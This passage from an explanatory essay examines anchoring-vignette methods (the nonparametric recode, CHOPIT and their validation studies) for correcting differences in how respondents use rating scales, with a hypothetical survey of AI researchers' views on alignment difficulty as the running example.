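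Analysts often number the categories from 1 to 5 and average them, as in the tables above. Averaging assumes that the step from "as hard" to "harder" is the same size as the step from "harder" to "much harder", which the questionnaire doesn't guarantee. This problem would remain even if everyone had the same thresholds.

Suppose everyone in group X ticks "harder", while half of group Y ticks "as hard" and the other half ticks "much harder". The order of the averages depends on the numbers the analyst assigns:

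| Numbers for the five categories | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 | 4.5 |

To find out how uneven the steps are in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then to arrange the eleven numbers along a line, to show how far apart they had meant them to be. They scored each person's spacing as

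C = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest possible standard deviation

so that 0 means perfectly even steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale. About 36% of people said they had wanted perfectly even steps, and roughly another third scored below 0.2. The average was 0.17. Differences between people were largely idiosyncratic, with demographic characteristics explaining less than 6% of them.

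That is only partly reassuring about averages. On a five-category scale, making one step twice as large as each of the others gives a score of 0.2, which is close to the average person's. The last two rows of the table are exactly that uneven, and they put groups X and Y in opposite orders. Verbal labels such as "harder" may also be less evenly spaced than numbers, which encourage people to think in equal steps.

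The study also does not show that people place their thresholds at the same points. A and B both have even steps, so they would score 0, yet they produce every distortion in the first table.

Analysts can check whether the choice of numbers could change which group has the higher average. At each boundary between categories, they compare the share of each group that ticked a category above it. If one group has the larger share at every boundary, no increasing set of numbers can reverse the order of the averages. Groups X and Y fail this check because X has the larger share above "as hard" and Y has the larger share above "harder".

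Passing the check does not show which group has the higher average belief. Goff describes a result by the economists Bond and Lang in which one group's ratings are higher throughout but its average underlying level is lower. This can happen because people who give the same rating may hold quite different beliefs.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the analyses in 73 published papers on wellbeing to see how often the numbers assigned to answers affected the results. For about 60% of the 28,522 estimates, some increasing set of numbers could reverse the direction. When the steps between numbers were about as uneven as the average respondent's, about 25% could be reversed, but these almost never included a paper's main results if those were statistically significant at the 5% level.

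Comparisons of size were much less reliable. For example, the estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income varied substantially even across plausible spacings of the response options. An alignment survey that found a large, clear difference between two groups could therefore support a claim about which group gave higher ratings, but a claim that one group was "twice as pessimistic" would depend heavily on the numbers the analyst chose for those options.

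## How do ratings of shared scenarios correct the main rating?

The simplest correction compares each respondent's main rating with their own ratings of the vignettes. If someone rates both alignment and the hardest vignette "harder", the analyst records that the two ratings are equal and ignores the word itself. King and colleagues call this method nonparametric because it assumes no particular mathematical form for beliefs or thresholds. It does assume response consistency and vignette equivalence. The analyst must also rank the vignettes from easiest to hardest and use the same ranking for every respondent.

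With three vignettes, the main rating becomes a position from 1 to 7:

| Main rating, compared with the respondent's own vignette ratings | Position |
|---|---|
| Below the first vignette | 1 |
| Level with the first | 2 |
| Between the first and the second | 3 |
| Level with the second | 4 |
| Between the second and the third | 5 |
| Level with the third | 6 |
| Above the third | 7 |

Each further vignette adds two positions. In general, let y be the main rating and let z1, z2, …, zJ be the ratings of J vignettes in the agreed order. The position C is then:

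C = 1 if y < z1, C = 2 if y = z1, C = 3 if z1 < y < z2, and so on up to C = 2J + 1 if y > zJ

An even-numbered position means that the main rating equals a vignette's rating. Only the order of a respondent's ratings matters, so someone who uses categories 1 to 3 and someone who uses categories 3 to 5 can end up in the same position.

The invented respondents A and B show what this achieves. Suppose they rate three vignettes whose difficulty is 3, 5 and 7 on the line from 0 to 10. A, whose thresholds are 2, 4, 6 and 8, gives them ratings of 2, 3 and 4. B, whose thresholds are 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5, gives them 3, 4 and 5. Here are the four comparisons that their raw ratings distorted:

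| A believes | B believes | Raw ratings of A and B | Corrected positions of A and B | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 4.5 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 4 | The hidden gap appears |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 4 | The reversal becomes a tie |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 6 | The order stays right, but a small gap still looks large |
| 5 | 5 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 4 | The false gap disappears |

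In the first row, both respondents call alignment "harder", but A uses that word for the hardest vignette and B for the middle one, so A must mean something more difficult. In the second row, both respondents rate alignment the same as the middle vignette, so the correction removes the reversal but doesn't recover the true order.

### What coarse categories hide

A belief is level with a vignette when both fall in the same category, which can cover a wide range of difficulty. A's category 3 runs from 4 to 6, and B's category 4 runs from 4 to 5.5. Both categories contain the middle vignette, at 5, along with beliefs well above and below it, so beliefs of 5.5 and 4.5 end up in the same position.

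The recode does not completely remove differential scale use, because the edges of these ranges still depend on each respondent's thresholds. If A and B both believe the difficulty is 5.8, A's rating of 3 is recoded to position 4 and B's rating of 5 to position 6. If A believes it is 5.9 and B believes it is 5.6, the corrected positions are still 4 and 6, which puts the two in the wrong order. The recoded answer is exactly free of DIF, as King and colleagues describe it, only if the categories are so narrow that two cases with the same rating have practically the same difficulty.

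Even with wide categories, the respondent with the higher position is certain to be more pessimistic if an even number lies strictly between the two positions, both assumptions hold, and nobody makes random errors. For example, a respondent in position 5 places alignment above the middle vignette and one in position 3 places it below, so their thresholds cannot affect the order. The order is uncertain for respondents in positions 4 and 6, because only 5 lies between them.

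A scale with few categories also makes some positions impossible to reach. A and B both put the three vignettes in neighbouring categories, so neither can place alignment between two of them, and positions 3 and 5 stay empty. B cannot reach position 7 either, because B gives the hardest vignette the top rating. If B came to believe the difficulty was 10, B would still be in position 6, while A would reach position 7 with a belief of 8.5. This matters for a survey that includes very pessimistic researchers. Adding a harder vignette would not help for B, who would have to tick "much harder" for that one too. A scale with more categories at the top could help.

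### Two vignettes and a finer scale

If respondents answer on a fine scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100, two vignettes are enough to calculate a corrected value. King and colleagues explain the idea with the same equation that Hare and colleagues used for placements of politicians:

rating = shift + stretch × level

The levels have no natural units, so King and colleagues set the easier vignette's level to 0 and the harder one's to 1. The respondent's rating of the easier vignette, z1, then equals the shift, and the distance between the two vignette ratings, z2 − z1, equals the stretch. Solving for the level behind the main rating y gives:

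corrected level = (y − z1) / (z2 − z1)

Subtracting z1 removes the shift, and dividing by z2 − z1 removes the stretch. Suppose A's slider answer is always ten times the difficulty A perceives, and B differs from A by the same shift and stretch as before. They rate the vignettes at 3 and 7, and then alignment:

| Respondent | Believed difficulty | Easier vignette | Harder vignette | Alignment | Corrected level |
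|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 30 | 70 | 65 | 0.88 |
| B | 4.5 | 47 | 100 | 67 | 0.38 |

B's raw answer is slightly higher than A's. After correction, A places alignment most of the way from the easier vignette to the harder one, while B places it little more than a third of the way. If A's belief were 5.5, A's corrected level would be 0.63, still above B's. The slider therefore recovers their order, whereas five categories could only produce a tie.

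King and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and do not use it for their own data, because it assumes continuous answers without random error. When the two vignette ratings are close, a small error can greatly change the corrected level. A respondent who rates the vignettes 60 and 64 and alignment 70 gets a corrected level of 2.5. If an error lowers the second vignette rating to 62, the corrected level doubles to 5.

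If the vignette ratings are equal, the formula gives no answer. If they are in the wrong order, it can give an absurd one. Someone who rates the easier vignette 64, the harder one 60 and alignment 70 gets −1.5, far below the easier vignette, even though they rated alignment above both. The recode handles this case sensibly because it uses only how the main rating compares with each vignette.

### Ties and vignettes in the wrong order

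The recode still runs into trouble when the main rating coincides with tied vignettes or falls among misordered ones. It then meets more than one of the conditions that define the positions. The analyst keeps the whole range, from the lowest position whose condition holds to the highest. Wand, King and Lau, in *anchors*, a guide to software for vignette data, list all 13 ways in which a main rating and two vignette ratings can be arranged. Five of them have the vignettes in the right order without a tie, and each of those gives a single position. These are the other eight:

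| Arrangement of the ratings | Position |
|---|---|
| y < z1 = z2 | 1 |
| y = z1 = z2 | 2 to 4 |
| z1 = z2 < y | 5 |
| y < z2 < z1 | 1 |
| y = z2 < z1 | 1 to 4 |
| z2 < y < z1 | 1 to 5 |
| z2 < y = z1 | 2 to 5 |
| z2 < z1 < y | 5 |

Ties and misorderings do no harm if the respondent rates alignment below both vignettes or above both. The worst case is z2 < y < z1, where the respondent rates alignment below the supposedly easier vignette and above the supposedly harder one. Alignment's position relative to the vignettes then cannot be inferred from the answers.

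Ranges are common in practice. Wand and colleagues analyse a survey in which 3,500 people rated how free they were to express themselves without fear of government reprisal. They also rated six invented characters, from Kay, who often criticises the government in newspapers, to Sonny, who says nothing about it even when alone at home with his family. There were only five answer categories, so everyone who rated all six characters had to give at least two the same rating. 233 people gave all six the same rating, and only 773 used two or more categories without putting any pair in the wrong order.

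Some of the misordering came from the researchers' ranking. They had ranked Kay as freer than Michael, who speaks openly although he knows that the government disapproves of criticism. But 32% of respondents rated Michael as freer, 24% chose Kay, and the rest rated them equal. When Wand and colleagues swapped these two characters and one other pair, the number of people with no misordering rose to 1,246. Analysts may use the respondents' consensus order in this way, as long as they apply it to everyone.

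Using fewer vignettes also leaves fewer respondents with a range. With four of the six characters, 1,013 respondents still had a range, and for 19 of them it covered the whole scale from 1 to 9. With only two characters, 196 respondents had a range when the two were Kay and Sonny, who are very different, and 684 had one when they were Kay and Michael.

### Answers known only to lie in a range

An analyst could drop everyone whose position is a range, but this wastes data, and it biases the results if people who tie or misorder vignettes differ from the rest. The analyst could instead split each person equally among the possible positions, so that someone with the range 2 to 4 counts as a third of a person at each of 2, 3 and 4. King and colleagues did this in 2004, but King called it "wrong, but simple" in his 2007 lecture slides, *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey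 Responses*.

A better method comes from King and Wand (2006), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*. It uses what the analyst knows about similar respondents. If a person's position lies somewhere between m and n, the probability of a particular position j in that range is:

P(j, given the range) = P(j) / [P(m) + … + P(n)]

Here P(j) is the probability that someone with the same measured traits is in position j. The analyst estimates these probabilities with an ordered probit, the standard model for ordered categories. It assumes that an underlying level is normally distributed around a value predicted from people's traits, and that cut-off points divide this level into positions. King and Wand extended the model to use ranges too. A range from 2 to 4 counts as evidence that the underlying level lies between the bottom of position 2 and the top of position 4.

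Suppose the model predicts that people like a given respondent have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% for positions 1 to 5 (these numbers are invented). If the respondent's range is 2 to 4, those three positions have a total probability of 75%. The method divides each position's probability by 75%, which gives 27% for position 2, 40% for position 3 and 33% for position 4. Respondents with a single known position keep it whatever the model predicts, so a poor model can cause errors only for respondents with ranges.

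The choice between these methods can change the results noticeably. Equal splitting tends to add respondents to positions that few people occupy. In the free expression survey, with four vignettes, 0.9% of respondents were definitely in position 3. Equal splitting raised that share to 5.1%, while the model raised it to 2.1%.

Wand and colleagues also describe a worst case, in which the analyst assigns the ranges so that respondents bunch together as much as possible. This put 31% of people in position 7, compared with 18% under the model. If a conclusion holds in the worst case, how the analyst treats the ranges matters little to it.

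In an alignment survey, someone might tick "much harder" for alignment and for all three vignettes. Their corrected rating could then be anywhere from 2 to 6, and the model would place them within that range largely by where others with the same traits tend to fall. That is a weak basis for describing an unusually pessimistic researcher, so it is safer to treat their position as unknown and use the model only to compare groups.

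### Political influence in China and Mexico

King and colleagues first tried the recode on their question about how much say people have in government. People in two Chinese provinces (430) and three Mexican provinces (551) answered it in 2002 and also rated the five characters who lack clean drinking water. From most say to least, the characters are Alison; Imelda, who is collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties; Jane, who thinks it futile to vote for the opposition because the government is certain to win; Toshiro, whose local leaders have said that industrial development matters more than clean water; and Moses.

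Mexican voters had recently removed the party that had governed for 71 years, in an election that observers widely judged free and fair. Nothing similar had happened in China, yet Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexicans did. The recode put Mexico ahead.

Of the Chinese respondents, 40% rated their own say below that of Moses, so they must have given him at least "Little say", the second-lowest category. That is a generous rating for a man who cannot vote and believes nobody in government cares. These respondents may use "Little say" to mean almost no influence, which is how King and colleagues interpret such answers. Some may instead have read the story differently than intended, for example by taking Moses's hope that something will be done as a sign that it would be. The recode cannot distinguish these explanations because it relies on the assumption that everyone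 perceives the same amount of say in the story.

The study also had no direct measure of political influence to check the corrected answers against, whereas ratings of eyesight can be checked with an eye test. King and colleagues relied instead on what they knew about the two political systems. They also describe the surveys as pretests, so the results strictly apply only to the provinces surveyed. Even so, if the corrected order is right, the effect of thresholds was large enough that comparing the raw answers would have led to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

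### A model of the thresholds

King and colleagues also developed a statistical version of the correction, often called CHOPIT, for "compound hierarchical ordered probit". An ordinary ordered probit gives everyone the same thresholds, whereas CHOPIT lets them vary with respondents' traits and estimates that variation from the vignette ratings. For alignment, the traits might include a respondent's research field, years of experience and type of employer.

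With one main question, the equation for believed difficulty is:

dᵢ = βXᵢ

Xᵢ stands for the traits of respondent i that may affect belief, and β for the size of their effects. When respondents answer the main question, they perceive this level with some random error:

perceived difficulty of alignment = dᵢ + eᵢ,  where eᵢ is normal with variance 1

Each vignette j has its own level, θⱼ, which respondents also perceive with error:

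perceived difficulty of vignette j = θⱼ + uᵢⱼ,  where uᵢⱼ is normal with variance σ²

Respondents turn both perceptions into ratings with the same thresholds:

τᵢ(1) = γ₁Vᵢ

τᵢ(k) = τᵢ(k−1) + exp(γₖVᵢ)  for every later threshold k

Vᵢ stands for the traits that may affect thresholds, and the γs are the sizes of their effects. These traits can be the same as those in Xᵢ. The exponential function is always positive, so each threshold is higher than the one before it.

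These equations include both assumptions of the vignette method. Vignette equivalence means that the vignette has the same level for everyone, so θⱼ has no respondent subscript. Response consistency means that the same γs apply to the vignettes and the main question.

These restrictions let the model separate beliefs from thresholds. Suppose researchers at safety organisations believe alignment is harder than other researchers do, by an amount b, and all their thresholds are higher by an amount g. The main ratings then show only the combined difference, b − g. But the safety researchers' vignette ratings look lower by g, because the vignettes are the same for everyone. Adding g back to the difference in the main ratings leaves b. The analyst also has to set the model's zero point, by leaving a constant out of the equation for dᵢ, and its unit of measurement, by fixing the variance of eᵢ at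 1.

King and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated data sets in which one country had both a higher level and higher thresholds, each by one unit. An ordered probit estimated no difference between the countries because the two effects cancelled out. CHOPIT recovered the one-unit difference almost exactly on average. They generated the data from the model itself, so the simulation shows that the estimation works when the model is correct, but it does not test whether real respondents behave as the model assumes.

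### What the model found in China and Mexico

King and colleagues then applied both models to the Chinese and Mexican answers, controlling for age, sex and education. The ordinary ordered probit gave a coefficient of 0.670 for living in China, so Chinese respondents appeared to have more say in government than comparable Mexicans, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. With CHOPIT, the coefficient was −0.364, with a standard error of 0.090.

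The change comes from differences in the thresholds. CHOPIT estimated that the Chinese respondents moved from "No say at all" to "Little say" at a point 1.06 units lower than the Mexicans did, and their other three thresholds were lower too. Subtracting the threshold difference of −1.06 from the real difference of −0.36 gives an apparent difference of about +0.70, close to the ordinary model's estimate. The match is not exact because the four thresholds did not all differ by the same amount.

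The effect of education was 0.020 in both models. Education was only weakly related to most of the thresholds, so there was little to correct. An alignment survey could likewise find that correction changes some group differences and leaves others almost the same.

The model's estimates put all five vignettes in the order King and colleagues expected, although the model does not impose any order. But the distances between the vignettes were small. Alison's level was only 0.66 units above Moses's, while the random error in perceiving each vignette had a standard deviation of 0.79. About 28% of respondents would therefore perceive Moses as having more say than Alison by chance, so misordered ratings are weak evidence that a respondent misunderstood the vignettes. King and colleagues advise looking for misorderings that are systematically related to some trait, which random error would not produce.

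### Vignettes for only some respondents

CHOPIT needs vignette ratings from only some respondents. The analyst can use their ratings to estimate how thresholds depend on traits, then predict the other respondents' thresholds from their traits. Those who rate the vignettes should be a random sample of the same population, because otherwise the relationship might not hold for the rest.

This can make a survey much shorter. *Anchoring Vignettes* suggests that four vignettes may be enough, with each respondent rating only one, if the researchers know roughly where the main ratings will fall and have measured traits that predict thresholds well. The guide calls this an optimistic guess. In principle, CHOPIT can work with a single vignette, but the guide recommends several because good ones are hard to write. The recode can't be shortened this way because it compares each person's main rating with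 their own vignette ratings.

Giving the vignettes to only a random subset of respondents would have been useful in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked most of its questions that way. The model may need more respondents than the roughly 125 alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey. King and colleagues used 981 Chinese and Mexican respondents to estimate 30 quantities, 20 of which described the thresholds. A smaller survey would have to use fewer traits.

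### Threshold differences that the model misses

CHOPIT corrects only for threshold differences that measured traits can predict. If A and B match on every trait in the survey, including field and experience, the model gives them the same thresholds. If both also tick "harder", it gives them the same estimated belief, although A's actual belief is 6.5 and B's is 4.5. The recode uses their own vignette ratings and puts A in position 6 and B in position 4.

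This limitation could be serious for comparisons between individuals. If demographic characteristics explain as little of AI researchers' scale use as they did among the online workers Benjamin and colleagues studied, a model based on demographics would not correct most individual differences in scale use. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends that researchers without good predictors of thresholds have everyone rate the vignettes and then use the recode. Some models for expert panels estimate thresholds for each person, but they need many ratings from each expert.

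To compare groups, the analyst has to include group membership among the traits that may affect thresholds. Suppose a survey compares researchers at safety organisations with those at universities. If type of employer appears in Xᵢ but not in Vᵢ, the model treats the two groups' thresholds as the same, apart from differences due to other traits. Any remaining threshold difference would then appear as a difference in belief. If type of employer is in both, the analyst can use the vignettes to estimate how much of the gap comes from scale use. Individual differences in scale use within each group would remain uncorrected, but they would distort the comparison much less.

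King and colleagues check for missing traits by comparing main ratings with vignette ratings among people with the same values of all the traits in Vᵢ. The two sets of ratings should be unrelated. If people who rate the vignettes high also tend to rate the main question high, they probably share low thresholds that the measured traits don't predict, and the analyst should add traits.

In an alignment survey, pessimists could rate the vignettes as harder even if they use the same thresholds as everyone else, because they see more difficulty in the scenarios. CHOPIT would then treat part of their pessimism as a difference in how they use the scale and remove it. Adding respondent traits that identify pessimists more accurately would make this error worse, because the model would attribute more of the difference in vignette ratings to thresholds.

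## Has the correction worked where the truth could be checked?

King and colleagues had an outside measure for eyesight, which they lacked for political influence. In late 2000 and early 2001, surveys for the World Health Organization asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone they knew across the road. The answers ranged from "none" to "extreme/cannot do". A random half of the respondents rated vignettes, such as one about Angela, who needs glasses to read newsprint but can recognise faces from across 10 metres. A random half also took an eye test, in which they said which way progressively smaller letter Es faced.

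Higher numbers in this table mean worse sight:

| Measure | Slovakia | China | Slovakia minus China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye chart, in metres | 8.0 | 10.8 | −2.8 |
| Uncorrected ratings | 0.660 | 0.673 | −0.013 |
| Corrected ratings | 0.286 | 0.749 | −0.463 |

The eye chart figure is how far away someone with normal sight would have to stand to see as well as the respondent does at 6 metres. By that measure, sight was much worse in China, where glasses were not generally available, than in Slovakia. People's ratings of their own sight did not differ between the countries before correction. After correction with CHOPIT, the statistical model of thresholds, the ratings were clearly worse in China, in line with the eye chart. According to the model, Slovaks had stricter standards for their own sight and so reported more difficulty than Chinese respondents who saw equally well.

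This result is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two averages. The eye chart and the model use different units, so the chart can confirm the direction of the corrected gap but not its size. A random correction would have got the direction right half the time. The comparison also doesn't test whether the method puts individuals in the right order.

Outside measures also contain errors. King and colleagues tried using tests to measure other outcomes and found that some of the tests contained more error than uncorrected self-ratings.

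### Drinking, memory and walking

*Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2007) tested the correction on individuals, using a web survey that about 3,500 students in Dublin completed. Those who drank described their own drinking as mild, moderate, some cause for concern, excessive or extreme. They used the same words for invented students, such as John, who has 5 or 6 drinks on a night out. They also reported how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day.

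That count is also self-reported, but its categories are numbers, so students with different ideas of "moderate" can still answer it the same way. To check whether students disagreed about what a drink was, the survey gave a random half of them a definition. The definition made no significant difference to how students described their own drinking.

Heavy drinkers judged others about as leniently as themselves, as response consistency predicts. Among students who typically had 7 to 9 drinks, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same of an invented student who had 7 to 10. Among all students, 38.7% rated the invented student's drinking that way. The heavy drinkers' ratings matched less closely at the mild end of the scale, where 6.6% called their own drinking mild and only 1.0% said so of the invented student's.

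After correcting for scale use, the correlation between the students' descriptions of their drinking and their number of drinks rose from 0.636 to 0.734. The correction also widened the gap in rated drinking between Irish and foreign students. Foreign students often used "moderate" for what Irish students called "mild", so the raw ratings had understated how much more the Irish students drank.

A formal test gave a less clear result. Van Soest and colleagues rejected a model that assumed both response consistency and that the two measures captured exactly the same thing. They could not tell which assumption had failed, but they suspected the second, because the number of drinks per occasion leaves out how often someone drinks. A model that kept response consistency and dropped the other assumption did better on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. *Validating the use of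 anchoring vignettes for the correction of response scale* (2011), the version published in a statistics journal, reports the same result.

The method did worse with older people's ratings of their health in England. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) studied 1,782 people aged 50 and over who rated their difficulty concentrating or remembering things, and 1,280 people aged 60 and over who rated their problems moving around. Each respondent also rated three vignettes on each subject. For comparison, the survey included nine tests of memory and other mental skills, a timed eight-foot walk, and specific questions, such as whether the person could climb a flight of stairs without resting.

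Correction lowered the correlation between the self-ratings and these measures, when it should have raised it. The correlation fell from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. Bago d'Uva and colleagues mention that a study of older people across Europe by Vonková and Hullegie found a similarly disappointing effect for cognition, though not for mobility.

The Irish drinking correction may have had an advantage over the English one. Van Soest and colleagues let each student have a personal shift in thresholds, which they could estimate because every student rated several vignettes. The English model predicted thresholds only from traits such as age, wealth and education, so it could not correct for differences between people with the same traits. That could explain a small improvement, but not why the correlations fell.

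### How the English study tested the assumptions

Bago d'Uva and colleagues estimated people's thresholds first from the vignettes, as usual, and then from the objective measures. In the second method, if two groups had the same test scores but one reported more difficulty, the researchers attributed the difference to thresholds. If response consistency holds, both methods should give the same thresholds.

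This test also assumes that vignette equivalence holds and that the objective measures capture every relevant difference between the groups. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore added a weaker test that compares only the distances between thresholds. If one group perceives every vignette as worse by the same amount, all its estimated thresholds shift equally. The distances between them don't change, so this error cannot make the weaker test fail.

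They tested vignette equivalence with a similar idea. If everyone perceives vignette 1 at level θ₁ and vignette 2 at level θ₂, the distance θ₂ − θ₁ must be the same for every group, whatever thresholds its members use. If the wealthy see a larger distance between the two vignettes than the poor do, the two groups perceive at least one vignette differently.

The table gives the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if the condition being tested were true:

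| Condition tested | Cognition | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods give the same thresholds | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| Both methods give the same distances between thresholds | 0.287 | 0.026 |
| All groups perceive the same distances between vignettes | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

Both assumptions failed for mobility. For cognition, vignette equivalence failed, but response consistency may have held. Differences in how people perceived the vignettes could be enough to explain why the first test failed.

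People under 65 who were not working reported more trouble with memory and concentration than their test scores implied, but they did not judge the vignettes more harshly. Bago d'Uva and colleagues had expected this, because someone out of work may want to justify it by reporting poor health but has no such motive when rating an invented person. This group is particularly relevant to alignment surveys because an AI researcher with a public position on alignment could have a similar motive. The evidence that people out of work had this motive is mixed, because the tests may have missed abilities that help people stay in work, and the same group showed no clear inconsistency in rating mobility.

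### Health surveys in many countries

Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested some of the world's most widely used health vignettes. They used data from 52,388 people in ten countries who took part in World Health Organization surveys, and from 4,528 people in an American survey of older adults. They found encouraging results for response consistency, but vignette equivalence failed substantially, both between countries and between socioeconomic groups. They concluded that these vignettes did not make people's health ratings comparable.

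*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* covers mobility and cognition among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Like the English study, it compares thresholds estimated from vignettes with thresholds estimated from objective measures. Both assumptions, response consistency and vignette equivalence, failed between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in India and most of the African countries but failed in Tanzania and most of the Asian countries.

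Both studies found that people in different countries perceive the vignettes differently, but their results on response consistency conflict. Both used data from the World Health Organization's study of ageing, so they are not fully independent. However, the English survey also found evidence against vignette equivalence, within a single country.

### Students' ratings of their teachers

PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, used vignettes in 2012 to correct students' ratings of their mathematics teachers. He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017), in *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, analysed answers from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. One set of vignettes described how much support a teacher gives, and another described how well a teacher controls the class.

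PISA had no direct measure of teacher support or classroom control, so He and colleagues tested predictive validity, which is whether the ratings relate to other measures as expected in theory. Students with supportive teachers should tend to do better in mathematics. The link between support and mathematics scores was slightly negative with raw ratings, at −0.020 on a standardised scale, and about 0.10 with corrected ratings. The link for classroom control rose from 0.047 to 0.114 with two vignettes and 0.184 with three. After correction, the scales also came closer to meeting the statistical requirements for comparing countries.

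Better links with mathematics scores are weaker evidence than agreement with an eye chart, because the correction may depend on ability. Students who put the support vignettes in the wrong order averaged 454 points in mathematics, compared with 481 for the others. When a student's answers gave only a range of corrected positions, He and colleagues used the highest code in the range, which meant the least support. Weaker students were therefore more likely to receive a low corrected rating for support. This would tend to create a positive link between corrected ratings and mathematics scores even if the correction did nothing about differences in how students use the scale.

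The correction changed the country rankings substantially. Albania had the highest raw rating for teacher support, but Shanghai ranked highest after correction, with Hong Kong, Macao and Singapore close behind. He and colleagues took this as a sign that the vignettes had corrected for modesty in Asian students' answers. That may be right, but 63% of Albanian students had misordered the support vignettes, and without a separate measure of support nobody can tell which ranking is more accurate.

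### Evidence from vignette ratings alone

Some studies use vignettes to look for differences in scale use without checking the corrected answers against anything else. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) reports three national surveys in which Qatari citizens rated their economic wellbeing and political influence. Scale use varied with age, sex, education and social class, even though Qatar's citizens are unusually alike culturally. Ignoring this variation led to misleading conclusions. Anyone surveying AI researchers should likewise not assume that people in the same profession use the same thresholds.

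However, the Qatari result depends on vignette equivalence. If educated Qataris rate an invented family's finances as worse than other Qataris do, they may have stricter thresholds or may be imagining a poorer family. The study is strong evidence that people in a close-knit population rate the same description differently, but weaker evidence about why their ratings differ.

Lin and Lee, in *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*, offer a way to measure how large such differences are between countries. In early 2020 they asked about 2,000 people in each of nine European countries to place three invented parties on an eleven-point scale from left to right. Each party had positions on economic regulation, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity. Their measure is:

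R = variation linked to country / (variation linked to country + variation between vignettes)

The variation linked to country includes both a tendency to rate all the vignettes higher or lower and differences that affect only some of them. R is near 0 if ratings depend mainly on which party is described, and near 1 if they depend mainly on where the respondent lives. Lin and Lee found an R of 0.112 for their nine countries. For the Chinese and Mexican ratings of political influence, R was 0.903.

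The second figure partly reflects the choice of vignettes. If the variation linked to country is 1 and the variation between vignettes is 9, R is 0.1. If the vignettes are more alike, so that the variation between them is only 1, R rises to 0.5 even though the countries differ as much as before. The characters who lacked clean water were close together on the model's scale, which would have pushed R up.

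Lin and Lee conclude that people in Western Europe use the left–right scale in much the same way when they think about it in terms of policies. Hungary and Poland stood out. Lin and Lee note that left-wing parties in post-communist countries tend to be economically conservative. Hungarians and Poles may therefore have differed in how they understood the invented parties rather than in how they used the numbers. R includes both kinds of difference, and Lin and Lee had no outside measure to separate them.

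### Would better vignettes fix the failures?

Defenders of the method can reply that these failures come from badly written vignettes. King and colleagues argue that researchers have some control over whether the assumptions hold, because they can rewrite and retest the vignettes. In their own pretests, they asked how healthy someone is who can run 20 kilometres. When they interviewed people about their answers, some in sub-Saharan Africa explained that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar, or even mentally ill. They would have rated this person as less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometres.

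PISA's vignettes also had obvious flaws. The ones about teacher support described how often a teacher set homework and whether students got the answers back before exams, but the questions they were meant to correct hardly dealt with homework. In some schools, as He and colleagues point out, the concept of homework may not even exist. Each vignette also described two things at once, so students could disagree about which mattered more.

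Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study, used vignettes that described fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life without naming any disease, because earlier work suggested that general descriptions were less likely to violate the assumptions. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), who also say that vignettes often violate the assumptions, tried replacing text with pictures in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

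Two results from Indonesia show how much the choice of vignettes might matter. *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health* finds that correction increases the apparent benefit of education for older people's health. An earlier study of the general population there found the opposite, that raw ratings exaggerated this benefit. The later study used fewer and simpler vignettes, which may explain the contradiction, although it also had newer data and a narrower age range. If the vignettes were the cause, their design can change the direction of a correction, and a researcher with no outside measure would not know which set to trust.

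In the English results, both assumptions failed for mobility, even though the mobility vignettes described ordinary physical abilities, such as walking 200 metres without any problems. The survey told respondents to imagine people of their own age and background, and about 94% put the vignettes in a consistent order. Careless writing is therefore a less likely explanation for the English results.

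The evidence partly supports the defenders. Poor wording clearly causes some failures, and interviews can catch some of it before a survey begins. But none of these studies rewrote a set of vignettes that had failed and then showed against an outside measure that the correction now worked. The drinking vignettes did well partly because they could state the level as a number of drinks. Van Soest and colleagues warn that vignettes may work less well for vaguer subjects, because a short description always leaves something out. Alignment difficulty is vague in this sense, since it has no unit that a vignette could state.

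### Why alignment difficulty has no eye chart

To check corrected ratings of alignment difficulty, researchers would need to measure each respondent's belief without relying on the answer categories. Knowing how difficult alignment actually is would show who was right, but not whether the correction had recovered what each person believed. Tests of how often current AI models misbehave have the same limitation.

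The closest equivalent to the students' count of drinks would be a more concrete question about the same belief, such as how likely a particular alignment problem is to be solved by a given date. But students can remember how much they drank, whereas a researcher has to estimate a probability, and that estimate may also depend on funding or how fast AI is advancing. If corrected ratings matched these estimates better than raw ratings did, that would modestly support the correction. If they matched worse, the problem could be in either the corrected ratings or the estimates.

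Behaviour would be even harder to interpret. With PISA, one could at least expect good teaching to go with higher mathematics scores, but researchers who think alignment is very hard might be more likely to work on it because it needs the effort, or less likely because they expect to fail.

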